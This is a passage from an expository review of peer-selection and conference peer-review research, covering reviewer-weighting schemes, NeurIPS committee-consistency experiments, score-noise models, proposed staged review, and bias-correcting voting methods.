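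The most successful scheme, distance weights, measures a reviewer's average disagreement, d, with their co-reviewers about which papers to nominate. The reviewer's weight is (1 − d)^γ, so a larger γ lowers the weight more for the same disagreement. A paper wins if the reviewers who nominate it have at least half of the total weight of its reviewers.

Weighting reviewers' votes can make manipulation possible again. Suppose Ann reviews Ben's paper, and both of them review Carla's. If Ben expects Ann to reject his paper and nominate Carla's, he can refuse to nominate Carla's. Their disagreement makes Ann look less reliable, so her opinion of Ben's paper gets less weight.

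Two precautions prevent this. First, a reviewer's weight depends only on reviews of papers that this reviewer also read, so the effect of a false report cannot spread through the whole system. Second, Lev and colleagues split the authors into two groups, and each author reviews only papers from the other group, so nobody reviews the same paper as their own reviewer. If Ann reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews none of the papers she does, so he cannot influence her weight.

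To assign reviewers, a computer links each author to 2m authors in the other group and finds a closed tour that uses every link exactly once. Each time the tour reaches an author, that author reviews the next author's paper, so everyone reviews m papers and has m reviewers. Because the tour uses each link only once, no two authors review each other, which prevents the simplest exchange of favours.

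With these weights, adding a place can make an existing winner lose their selection, because the larger quota changes who disagrees with whom, which changes the weights. This never happens under equal weights.

### What the weights gain

Lev and colleagues tested the weights with 120 papers, 25 places and bundles of nine, and ran each setting 1,000 times. Some tests included random reviewers and others included contrarians.

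When only 20% of the reviewers were accurate and the rest voted at random, distance weights gave 2.28 times the recall of equal weights, partly because they selected more papers. Random votes spread the nominations thinly, which cut the number of winners under equal weights by a factor of four, whereas distance weights kept it close to 25. If equal weights selected a quarter as many papers as distance weights and found 1/2.28 as many of the true top 25, then a larger share of their winners were in the true top 25. An agency that has to spend its budget would still prefer distance weights, but one that can leave money unspent might prefer equal weights.

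When no reviewers were random, distance weights lowered recall by about 4%. The scheme penalized accurate reviewers for disagreements that arose only by chance or because their bundles differed.

The comparison with ExactDollarPartition is fairer, because in one set of tests Lev and colleagues made ExactDollarPartition select as many papers as PeerNomination had. When 40% of the reviewers were contrarians, PeerNomination with distance weights had 34% higher recall. When all reviewers were accurate, ExactDollarPartition did slightly better. The test does not show whether nominations are better than clusters, since only PeerNomination had weights. Adding weights to ExactDollarPartition would require a new way to assign papers, because with three or more clusters, two authors can review the same paper while one of them also reviews the other's paper.

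Lev and colleagues used a four-cluster assignment for the main experiments. This suits ExactDollarPartition but does not guarantee that weighted PeerNomination is impartial. When they repeated the contrarian tests with the two-group assignment, recall was, if anything, slightly higher.

All of these gains disappear once contrarians outnumber accurate reviewers. The majority on each paper is then usually wrong, so the weights suppress the votes of the reviewers who are right. No other way of using the votes can fix this, because a population with 70% contrarians produces the same pattern of votes as a population with 30% contrarians and the opposite true order. Only outside information could show which order is true, such as a few papers whose quality the organiser already knows. Without it, when exactly half the reviewers are contrarians, no procedure can guarantee a recall above 50%.

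Random reviewers do not create this problem. They do not agree with one another, so a small accurate minority can still stand out.

### Simulated reviewers and real ones

In all these experiments, the same model generates both the votes and the correct answer. A simulated reviewer who disagrees with an accurate majority is therefore always wrong, so ignoring such reviewers helps. But a real reviewer may disagree because nobody else noticed a flaw in the proof. The weights would then count against the only person who read the paper properly, and the simulation cannot measure that loss.

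The simulated errors are also independent. In real reviewing, most of a paper's reviewers may be misled by the same figure, and because they then agree with one another, they keep their weight. Each simulated reviewer is equally accurate on every paper, which makes past disagreements a good guide to the next vote. A real reviewer can be an expert on one paper in the bundle and know little about the next.

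The tests can still rule out procedures. Credible Subset's tendency to select nobody would be just as bad with real reviewers, and a procedure that cannot find the best papers under such convenient assumptions is unlikely to do so without them. But a lead of a few percentage points in recall is only weak evidence about which procedure would pick better papers at a real conference. Lev and colleagues acknowledge the lack of real data and point out that even an independent panel that ranked thousands of submissions would supply only more opinions, which might not be the best approximation of the truth.

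The largest real trials have taken place at telescopes, but they do not measure whether the best proposals won. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ALMA observatory in Chile used review by applicants for 1,497 proposals, with more than 1,000 reviewers. Applicants rated 73% of the comments as helpful, and rated comments from students about as highly as those from senior researchers.

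*The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes a small trial in which Canadian applicants ranked one another's proposals and the regular committee also graded them. The two results were somewhat correlated and agreed on the weakest proposals. The trial could not test agreement at the top, where it matters most, because the committee's favourites did not take part. The committee's grades are also noisy votes.

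### Friends and enemies

Impartiality removes only one motive for lying. A reviewer who cannot help their own paper can still help a friend's or harm an enemy's, and under PeerNomination a single false nomination may be enough. Aziz and his co-authors note that ExactDollarPartition resists a group of colluders if they are all in the same cluster, so an organiser who knows who they are can partly remedy the problem by putting them together.

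Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, show how much depends on what the organiser knows. In their model, each candidate either deserves the single prize or does not, and all the candidates know who does, so there is no noise. Candidates want first to win themselves, and then for their friends to win and their enemies to lose.

If the organiser knows who is neutral towards whom, it can use only the reports of neutral reviewers. This makes honesty optimal for everyone and always selects a deserving winner, as long as every pair of candidates shares a neutral reviewer. Without this knowledge, no procedure can both make honesty optimal and always choose a deserving candidate when there is one.

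The best alternatives that Bloch and colleagues study are a random dictatorship, in which one participant chosen by lot decides, and a contest restricted to two candidates. Both do better than drawing the winner at random, but either can pass over every deserving candidate. Conflict-of-interest forms help the organiser learn about some of the relationships. They work better for friendships than for feuds because rivals often don't leave a public record as co-authors and colleagues do.

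## Comparing the model with measured disagreement between reviewers

A real conference can review the same papers twice and count how often the decisions differ, although nobody can check those decisions against the true order of the papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, ran this experiment in 2014 and 2021.

### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly divided the reviewers into two committees, which independently judged about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random. Of the chosen papers, 166 went through both committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale as chairs in 2021 and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary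 as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same, expected from random choices | 75% | 77% |
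| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

The committees agreed more than random ones would, but in both years a paper accepted by one committee had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 of the papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but consistency did not visibly change.

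The 2021 figures slightly overstate the agreement. They count 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews and neither committee reached a decision. The committees split on 26.6% of the other 764 papers, compared with about 39% if both had chosen at random.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the chairs who had handled the split papers what the other committee had written. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had missed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had found, which is the kind of error the noise model assumes. In other cases the committees disagreed about how much a contribution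 was worth, and there may be no correct answer.

No conference seems to have repeated the experiment since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) counts only the 2014 and 2021 experiments as direct measurements. ICML, another machine-learning conference, ran a large randomised trial in 2026, but that trial compared rules about reviewers' use of AI (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Huang used public scores from a third conference, ICLR, to estimate how often two committees would disagree. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 are between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend.

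### The noise in a single review

The Condorcet and Mallows models produce pairwise votes and rankings, but NeurIPS reviewers give scores. In the score version of the noise model, each score is the paper's quality plus an independent random error. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* uses this version and assumes that both quality and error are normally distributed.

Let quality have a variance of 1 and the error in one review a variance of v. Averaging k reviews leaves the quality unchanged and divides the error variance by k, so a committee's mean score has variance 1 + v/k. Two committees' means have only the quality in common, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is

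1/(1 + v/k).

With three reviews per paper and the 2014 correlation of 0.55, this gives

v = 3 × (1/0.55 − 1) ≈ 2.45.

The variance of the error in one review is therefore almost two and a half times the variance of quality. The correlation between a single review and quality is 1/√(1 + v), or 0.54, and the correlation between two reviews of the same paper is 0.29.

The estimate of v is rough. Moving the 2014 correlation by one standard error in either direction changes v to 1.9 or 3.2. The estimate also assumes three reviews per paper, but the 2014 papers had about 3.6 each, which would make v about 2.9. For 2021, Huang counted an average of 3.9 reviews per paper, which gives a v of about 2.7 with the correlation of 0.586.

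At v = 2.45, a reviewer puts two randomly chosen papers in the right order about 68% of the time. Unlike Condorcet's p, the chance of ordering a pair correctly depends on how much the papers differ in quality. It is 59% for papers half a standard deviation apart and 82% for papers two standard deviations apart.

In a Mallows model with 130 proposals, a reviewer who orders 68% of pairs correctly has a dispersion φ of about 0.97. If NeurIPS reviewers are typical, the peer-selection simulations with 130 proposals mostly used reviewers who were far more accurate than real ones.

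Cortes and Lawrence estimated a lower noise level with a different method. They fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from the whole 2014 conference and split the variance into 1.28 for the papers' quality, 0.24 for the leniency of individual reviewers and 1.27 for opinions that other reviewers did not share. So about half of the variation in scores was subjective after correcting for leniency. They consider this consistent with the measured correlation of 0.55, since 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) is 0.50.

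But 0.50 is the predicted correlation between two single reviews, while 0.55 is the measured correlation between the mean scores of two committees. With three reviews per committee, their fit predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the means, well above the measured 0.55. It also predicts that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first accepted, compared with the observed half.

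One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper influence one another. A model fitted to their scores then treats the resulting agreement as a shared perception of quality. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. In ICLR's final scores, the noise is between 1.1 and 1.7 times the variance of quality, but in the scores reviewers gave before any discussion, it is between 2.7 and 4.2 times. Huang's method, which uses final scores, also underestimates disagreement. It predicts splits on 21.9% of the 2021 NeurIPS papers that reached a decision, but the actual figure was 26.6%.

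### What three reviews can select

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* sets the noise at 2.45 and simulates a conference that accepts the 24.5% of papers with the highest mean of three reviews. The table shows how often the conference accepts papers of each true rank. The last column is for a staged process, explained below.

| True rank among submissions | Accepted with three reviews | Accepted by the staged process |
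|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 0.5–3% | 90% | 99% |
| 3–10% | 74% | 95.5% |
| 10–25% | 51% | 68.5% |
| 25–50% | 26% | 18% |
| Bottom half | 5% | 0.3% |

With three reviews, the conference selects 63% of the true top quarter, and about one accepted paper in ten comes from the bottom half. This is better than the NeurIPS experiments might suggest. Two committees that each select 63% of the true top quarter share only half of their accepted papers, because both make errors.

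More reviews improve the selection slowly. With eight reviews per paper instead of three, the conference accepts 90% of the papers in the top 3–10%, up from 74%. At two hours per review, the reviewing time rises from 6 hours per submission to 16.

The simulation matches two measurements that were not used to set v. When it runs the conference twice, 50.5% of the accepted papers are the same, compared with 50% and 49% in the real experiments. If each committee instead picks only the top 3.2% by mean score, the overlap is 24%, compared with about 25% in the 2021 data. The first match is not very surprising, because for normally distributed scores the overlap follows from the correlation and the acceptance rate. It mainly shows that the normal distribution fits and that the committees largely followed the scores. The second match is based on fewer than 30 papers per committee.

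The drop from 50% to 24% occurs with the same noise in both cases, so lower agreement about the very best papers does not show that reviewers are worse at judging them. For the same reason, a more selective conference chooses more arbitrarily. In the simulation, a conference that accepts 10% of submissions accepts only 51% of the papers that are truly in the top tenth.

The real committees agreed even less about which papers to highlight. In 2021 they chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three were on both lists. To reproduce this, the simulation adds a further error, with a variance of 2, when the chairs choose. A paper in the top 0.5% then has a 37% chance of a special presentation, compared with 66% if papers were chosen by mean score. But an overlap of three papers is weak evidence for the size of this error. The chairs also considered whether a paper would interest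 a broad audience, so some of what the simulation treats as noise may be a different criterion.

### A staged alternative

The simulation's main purpose is to find a better use of reviewers' time. Its preferred process has three stages:

1. An AI system checks every paper for clarity and basic errors, and turns back a fifth of them.
2. Authors of other submissions read short summaries of the remaining papers and sort them in sets of ten. Each paper goes through twenty such sorts, each by a different person.
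3. The best 30% of submissions get three full reviews each. The final ranking combines these reviews with the sorts.

At six minutes per summary and two hours per review, the cost per submission is

0.8 × 20 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 × 2 = 3.4 hours,

compared with 6 hours today. The staged process finds 81% of the true top quarter, and a second run accepts 73% of the same papers.

These gains depend on the AI check and each reading of a summary being as accurate as a full review. If a reader learns as much from six minutes with a summary as from two hours with the paper, replacing three judgements with twenty is bound to help, but nobody has measured whether this is so. The closest evidence comes from the ALMA observatory, where applicants each rank ten short proposals. Their rankings vary about as much as the independent scores of panel members did, but these applicants read the actual proposals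 rather than summaries.

The process keeps its advantage even if this assumption is quite far off. If the sorts are three times as noisy as full reviews, it still accepts 86% of the papers in the top 3–10%. That share falls to today's 74% only if all the judgements by fellow authors are six times as noisy. A quicker version, which takes 2 hours per submission, matches today's recall of 63% under the original assumption, but its recall drops to 52% when the sorts are three times as noisy.

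The results also depend on readers making independent errors. If everyone who reads a paper in the same round shares part of the error, averaging twenty readers' judgments does not remove that part, and the acceptance rate for the top 3–10% falls from 95.5% to 81.5%. The simulation also assumes that everyone is honest, although the process is not impartial. Authors whose papers fail before the last stage receive no written review.

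The same simulation tests limits on submissions, which several conferences have adopted to reduce the reviewing load. ICLR's restriction on authors who have never published at a major conference blocks 3.6% of papers and does not improve the selection. A past acceptance is weak evidence of an author's ability in this model, because the same noisy reviews produced it. A limit of two papers per lead author cuts reviewing hours by about a quarter, but it also prevents about 6% of the papers in the true top 3% from being submitted.

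### Agreement without accuracy

In the score model, quality is whatever the reviewers' judgements have in common. If every reviewer overrates polished writing, polished writing counts as quality, and the committees' agreement about it raises the correlation. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept the papers with the most references. Their decisions would be perfectly consistent but not correct.

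*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* shows that agreement can rise while accuracy falls. One version of its simulation adds a presentation effect that every reviewer perceives in the same way, with half the variance of true quality. Two runs of today's process then share 56% of their accepted papers instead of 50%, but the process accepts only 66% of the papers in the true top 3–10% instead of 75%. The size of the effect is invented, since nobody has measured how much presentation sways reviewers.

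If each paper has one correct decision, then each of the 43 papers the two committees disagreed on in 2014 received one wrong decision. That makes at least 43 wrong decisions out of 332, or 13%. The experiment sets no useful upper limit, because both committees may have been wrong about any of the papers they agreed on.

Discussion among reviewers can also increase agreement without increasing accuracy. At ICLR in 2025, reviewers raised 30% of their scores after the first round and lowered only 1.5%, and they mostly raised scores that were below those of the other reviewers. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes in which reviewers learned nothing new about the papers. The correlation still rose, to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

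Real discussions may do better, because authors can correct a reviewer's mistake. The scores do not show how often this happens. But if discussion brought reviewers much closer to the truth, it should also have brought separate committees closer together. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the reviewers are AI systems. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) found that AI reviewers' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

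Cortes and Lawrence go further and argue that some inconsistency can be good. Since committees will make errors, it may be better for them to make different ones. An unusual kind of paper would never be accepted if every committee undervalued it, but it can succeed on a later attempt if only some do.

### Later citations of the 2014 papers

Cortes and Lawrence tested whether the scores predicted anything beyond other reviewers' scores by counting the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. Its correlation with the mean score was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among 680 rejected papers that they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

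Part of this contrast is a statistical effect. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a correlation is lower when one of the quantities varies less. If the same normal relationship between scores and citations held for all submissions, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The measured correlation among accepted papers is about two standard errors below 0.15. Reviewers may therefore be worse at telling good papers from very good ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the two measured correlations alone.

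The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.3 across all submissions. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) describes the 2014 scores as moderately correlated with citations, which is reasonable for all submissions but not for the accepted papers.

Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, and predicted them better than the reviewers' scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. If so, citations partly reflect the same preferences as the reviews and are not an independent measure of merit. They also miss some kinds of influence, such as use in industry. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, but this suggests that the reviewers made a mistake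 only if citations fairly measure what they were asked to judge.

### Noise and the reviewing load

Many researchers believe that reviews get worse as conferences grow, because tired reviewers spend less time on each paper. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, build this into a model. If only a share w of the submissions reaches the reviewers, the standard deviation of the error is

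σ × w^β,

where σ is its value when reviewers have to read everything, and β sets how strongly the load affects them. Tang and colleagues use the model to study a lottery that removes some papers before review, and set β to 8 in most of their calculations. Removing 10% of the papers then cuts the error by 57%.

The effect appears far weaker in real data. Tang and colleagues fitted ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimated β at about 0.06, so removing 10% of the papers would cut the error by less than 1%. They describe a β of 8 as illustrative and 0.06 as a lower bound, partly because the number of reviews per paper rose from three to four over the period, which averaged out more of the error.

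But individual reviews did not become noticeably noisier either, at least in the later years. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation among reviews of the same paper was 0.131 in 2022 and 0.132 in 2025, while the number of papers more than tripled. Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because ICLR changed its rating scale. Tang and colleagues leave out 2020, when disagreement was unusually high, and attribute the disagreement to the pandemic. According to Huang, ICLR used only four widely spaced scores that year, which may explain the disagreement better.

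Growth may have made reviews less informative in another way. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the noise in ICLR's first-round scores, relative to the variance of quality, rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. Up to 2025, the estimated variance between papers' scores fell by a third, while reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. The same amount of disagreement therefore made it harder to tell papers apart. The scores do not show whether the new submissions were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks.

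In 2027, changes to ICLR's rules reduced the accuracy of acceptance decisions more than the extra noise did. The average number of reviews per paper fell from about 3.9 to 3.1, and the number of possible scores fell from six to four. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, the share of accepted papers that belong in the true top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points that year, and these two changes account for 4.7 of those points. With three reviews and four possible scores, many papers have the same mean score, and 21% of the simulated submissions are tied exactly at the cut-off.

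## Where academic judgement departs from the model

The committee experiments show how much reviewers disagree, while the noise model offers an explanation. It treats every disagreement as an independent mistake about one true order, and assumes that all reviewers make mistakes at the same rate. Real reviewers violate each of these assumptions, and some violations do much more damage than others.

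### One true order

Reviewers who read a paper correctly may still disagree about it because they value different things, as the admirers and critics of paper C might. Lee (2015), quoted in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018), calls this "commensuration bias". Reviewers have to weigh criteria that have no common unit, and they weigh them differently even when given the same instructions.

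A conference can try to set the weights itself. In 2013 the AI conference AAAI asked reviewers to score papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria and told them how to turn the scores into a recommendation, though many ignored the instructions. The chairs wanted to favour exciting but imperfect papers over safe ones, so a "strong accept" required a 5 or 6 on any one criterion and no 1 on the others. By this rule, a very clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect also qualified.

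Noothigattu and colleagues instead infer the weights from the reviews, each of which contains scores on several criteria and an overall recommendation. They find the single function from criteria scores to recommendations that has the smallest total absolute difference from the reviewers' actual recommendations. The function can take any shape, as long as a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion never gets a lower recommendation. They then use the function to replace each reviewer's recommendation with the one that the whole community would typically give for the same scores.

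When the method was applied to 9,197 reviews from the 2017 IJCAI conference, its selection overlapped with the accepted papers by 79.2%, so about a fifth of the places would have gone to other papers. Different weights may not explain all of these changes, since chairs do not simply follow the scores.

In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the weights. In reviews from ICLR 2026, a paper's contribution score predicted its overall score far better than its soundness and presentation scores did, though all three mattered. They then measured the gap between each reviewer's overall score and the one the community's function gives for the same criteria scores. In a simplified model of how the conference decides, removing these gaps would change nearly 16% of decisions.

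This estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the gaps must come from carelessness, or from merits and faults that the three criteria do not cover. But a reviewer who first decides to reject a paper and then fills in low scores to match leaves no gap, even if the reviewer's values are very unusual.

The method also has theoretical problems. Noothigattu and colleagues chose absolute differences because it is the only measure in the family they considered that satisfies three axioms. One of these is that reviewers cannot pull the result towards their own recommendations by misreporting them. Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) object in *No Agreement Without Loss* that the proof assumes all reviewers give a paper the same score on each criterion, so they differ only in their values. Condorcet instead assumes that voters share their values but perceive the candidates differently.

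Barceló and colleagues show that without that assumption, an arbitrarily small misreport can bring a reviewer a large gain. Even with it, the method reduces to taking the median recommendation, so it ignores some clear differences. A paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 gets the same result as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8. Barceló and colleagues question whether anyone should use the method in practice. AAAI used it in 2022 to identify reviews with unusual weights, which is safer than using it to make decisions, provided that somebody reads those reviews.

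### Noise without a shared truth

A model can keep the noise without assuming a shared true ranking. In *PeerReview4All*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018) define a reviewer's personal score for a paper as the score that reviewer would give with unlimited time and perfect expertise. These scores can differ between reviewers. The actual review is the personal score plus random error, and the target is the average of the personal scores of the reviewers assigned to the paper.

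Suppose that, with unlimited time, everyone would give paper A a 7. Paper C is original but careless, so reviewers who value originality would give it a 9 and those who value care would give it a 4. If C gets two reviewers of the first kind and one of the second, it averages 7.3 and belongs above A. If it gets one of the first kind and two of the second, it averages 5.7 and belongs below A. The "true" top papers depend on which reviewers are assigned, and two committees can reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

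The statistical results hardly change if there is no shared truth. Stelmakh and colleagues study the simple average of the reviewers' scores and prove the same guarantee either way. If the gap between the last paper that deserves a place and the first that does not is large enough, their procedure finds the right set with high probability. The theory of averaging therefore requires only some fixed quantity that the noisy scores are centred on, which need not reflect a true order of merit.

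One reply to the objection is to define merit as the average opinion of everyone who might have reviewed the paper. Lu and Kong (2023) do this in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, where a paper's true quality is the average rating it would receive from reviewers with full expertise who put in full effort. A reviewer's unusual taste then becomes another source of random error, because chance decides which reviewers a paper gets.

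The NeurIPS experiments cannot separate taste from mistakes, because both lower the correlation between committees in the same way. Asking reviewers to judge a paper again after they had forgotten it could separate the two. Reviewers who prefer careful work would still prefer it, but they would probably not repeat a mistake. The drawback of defining the best paper as the one informed reviewers like most is that recruiting different reviewers can change which paper is best.

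Young replied by comparing the "truly best" candidate to the ether, the invisible medium that physicists once postulated to explain how light travels. Nobody could observe the ether, but we can judge a postulate by what follows from it. The comparison is less reassuring once we recall that physicists gave up the ether when they found they could explain light without it. The comparison suits Kemeny's rule, because Young also derived that rule from axioms that don't refer to a true order. It is less helpful for a study that measures recall, because recall has no meaning without a true top k.

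Lev and colleagues reply by limiting the claim to communities where disputes about method are not central. A panel of specialists in one sub-field might meet this condition, but a conference that receives both theoretical and applied work probably does not. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning a separate function for each sub-community in such cases, but nobody had an efficient way to compute this when they wrote.

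### Independent errors

If every reviewer makes the same mistake about a paper, more reviews do not remove it. In the score version of the noise model, let a paper's quality have a variance of 1 and the private error in each review a variance of 2.5, which is close to the estimate from NeurIPS. Now add a second error that all reviewers of a paper share, such as being impressed by polished writing, and give it a variance of 0.5. Averaging k reviews divides only the private error by k, so the mean score has variance

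1 + 0.5 + 2.5/k,

and its correlation with quality is

1/√(1.5 + 2.5/k).

The table compares this with the case in which all errors are private. The last column is the correlation between the mean scores of two separate panels that both make the shared error.

| Reviews per paper | Correlation with quality, private errors only | Correlation with quality, with shared error | Correlation between two panels, with shared error |
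|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

As more reviewers read a paper, their mean score approaches its quality if their errors are all private. With a shared error, the correlation between mean score and quality can never exceed 0.82, however many reviewers there are. The two panels still come to agree almost perfectly as they grow, so comparing them would not reveal the shared error.

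Votes can behave even worse than averages. Lu and Kong give an example in which only 20% of careful readers would accept a paper, but half of its reviewers vote to accept without reading it properly, perhaps because it has a long proof. The other half split 20 to 80, so a random reviewer votes to accept with probability

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

By the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of 101 such reviewers wrongly accepts the paper about 98% of the time, and adding reviewers makes this error more likely.

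Other kinds of dependence are less harmful. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015), each conversation between two voters produces a noisy estimate of every candidate's quality, and each voter ranks the candidates by a weighted average of the estimates from their own conversations. Two voters who have talked to each other therefore share some errors. Even so, Kemeny's rule and other rules that follow pairwise majorities return the true order with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, provided no voter relies too heavily on a single conversation.

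This works because a voter who talks to few people shares errors with only those few, while a voter who talks to many averages out most of the noise. The errors in the conversations are also centred on the truth, unlike those caused by a shared bias towards long proofs. The result suggests that some discussion among reviewers need not make a large vote unreliable, but it holds in the limit of many voters, and a paper with three reviewers is far from that limit.

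The same paper shows that when some estimates are noisier than others, many rules based only on candidates' places on each list, including Borda's method, can fail, while the rules based on pairwise majorities still succeed. Suppose paper A has a quality of 1.1 but is hard to judge, so that reviewers' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 2. Paper B has a quality of 1, eight weak papers have a quality of 0, and reviewers judge all nine almost perfectly. A reviewer ranks A above B 52% of the time, so with enough reviewers a majority gets this pair right. But a reviewer ranks A above any given weak paper only 71% of the time, and B above it practically always. A's average Borda score per reviewer is therefore 6.2, against 8.5 for B. Borda's method thus penalises a paper for being hard to judge, which seems likely to hurt original work in particular.

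### Asking reviewers to predict one another

Votes alone cannot reveal an error that most voters share, so some methods collect more information. The best known is Prelec and colleagues' surprisingly popular method. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

For example, suppose 100 people are asked whether São Paulo is the capital of Brazil. Sixty say yes, and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 40 know that the capital is Brasília, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% of people to say yes. On average, people predict 76% for yes and 24% for no. "No" actually gets 40% of the votes, so it is surprisingly popular, and it is correct. The method relies on the well-informed minority knowing that it is a minority.

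Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, extended surprisingly popular voting to long rankings and tested it on 432 online workers, who ranked countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, with 36 items of each kind. Each question covered only five items, and the workers also predicted how others would answer. One version of the method finds the surprisingly popular order within each set of five and then combines these orders with an ordinary voting rule. Another combines the votes first and then applies the surprisingly popular correction to each pair of items. Both versions recovered the true rankings better than Borda's method, Copeland's method and other standard rules, which used only the votes.

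These questions have known answers. Lu and Kong argue that the method does not carry over directly to peer review because it needs a large crowd and an objective truth, whereas a paper has a few reviewers whose ratings might legitimately differ. Different papers also have different reviewers, and "accept" may be surprisingly popular for both of two papers competing for one place.

They propose a score that corrects for bias and can still rank papers:

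(share of accept votes − expected share) / √(covariance of two reviewers' votes).

The expected share of votes to accept and the covariance between two reviewers' votes can both be calculated from the reviewers' predictions. Suppose reviewers who vote to accept think another reviewer will vote to accept with probability a, and those who vote to reject think this will happen with probability b. The expected share is then e = b/(1 − a + b), and the covariance is e(1 − e)(a − b).

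Suppose papers are equally likely to have the support of 20%, 50% or 80% of careful readers. Paper A has 20% support and a long proof, so half of its reviewers accept it unread and its support rises to 60%. Paper B has a short proof and keeps its 50%. The raw votes favour A. But papers with long proofs get 75% support on average under this bias. If the reviewers know this, those who accept A will predict 77% and those who reject it will predict 69%. A's corrected score is

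(0.60 − 0.75)/√0.015 ≈ −1.22,

which is exactly the score it would get from careful readers, (0.20 − 0.50)/√0.06. B's score is 0, so B correctly comes out ahead. The subtraction removes the effect of the bias. The division makes up for the careless votes, which pull every paper's support towards the same value and so shrink the differences between papers.

The correction requires reviewers to know how the bias affects everyone else's votes, and to predict those votes as a perfect statistician would. Small errors in the predictions have large effects, because the method depends on the difference between two similar numbers. If those who reject paper A predict 73% instead of 69%, its score falls from −1.22 to −1.88.

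With three reviewers, the predictions also make no difference when the votes are unanimous. Lu and Kong's method gives a paper with three accept votes the highest possible score, and paper A would get three such votes about 22% of the time. The method also assumes that papers with long proofs are no better on average than other papers. If they are better, it removes an advantage they deserve. Lu and Kong answer that authors can easily manipulate signals such as proof length. That is a good reason to ignore these signals, but ignoring them does not make the ranking more accurate.

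In this method, reviewers give their predictions separately from their votes, unlike in the National Science Foundation's pilot. This keeps each reviewer's own opinion and adds information about how common that opinion is.

### Unequal competence

Hosseini and colleagues found that a mixture of experts and non-experts fitted their online workers' answers better than a single level of accuracy did. In a later paper, *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024), they found that three groups fitted such data better than two, with a large group between the experts and the non-experts. Each group follows a Mallows model around the same true order, but with its own dispersion.

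Majority voting still works when some voters are more accurate than others, as long as even the worst group does slightly better than chance. Suppose a fifth of the voters order a given pair correctly 90% of the time and the rest 52% of the time. A voter drawn at random is then right 59.6% of the time, so with enough voters the majority is almost certain to be right. But majority voting wastes information by counting all votes equally. If we knew who the experts were, the best rule would give each of them about 27 times the weight of another voter.

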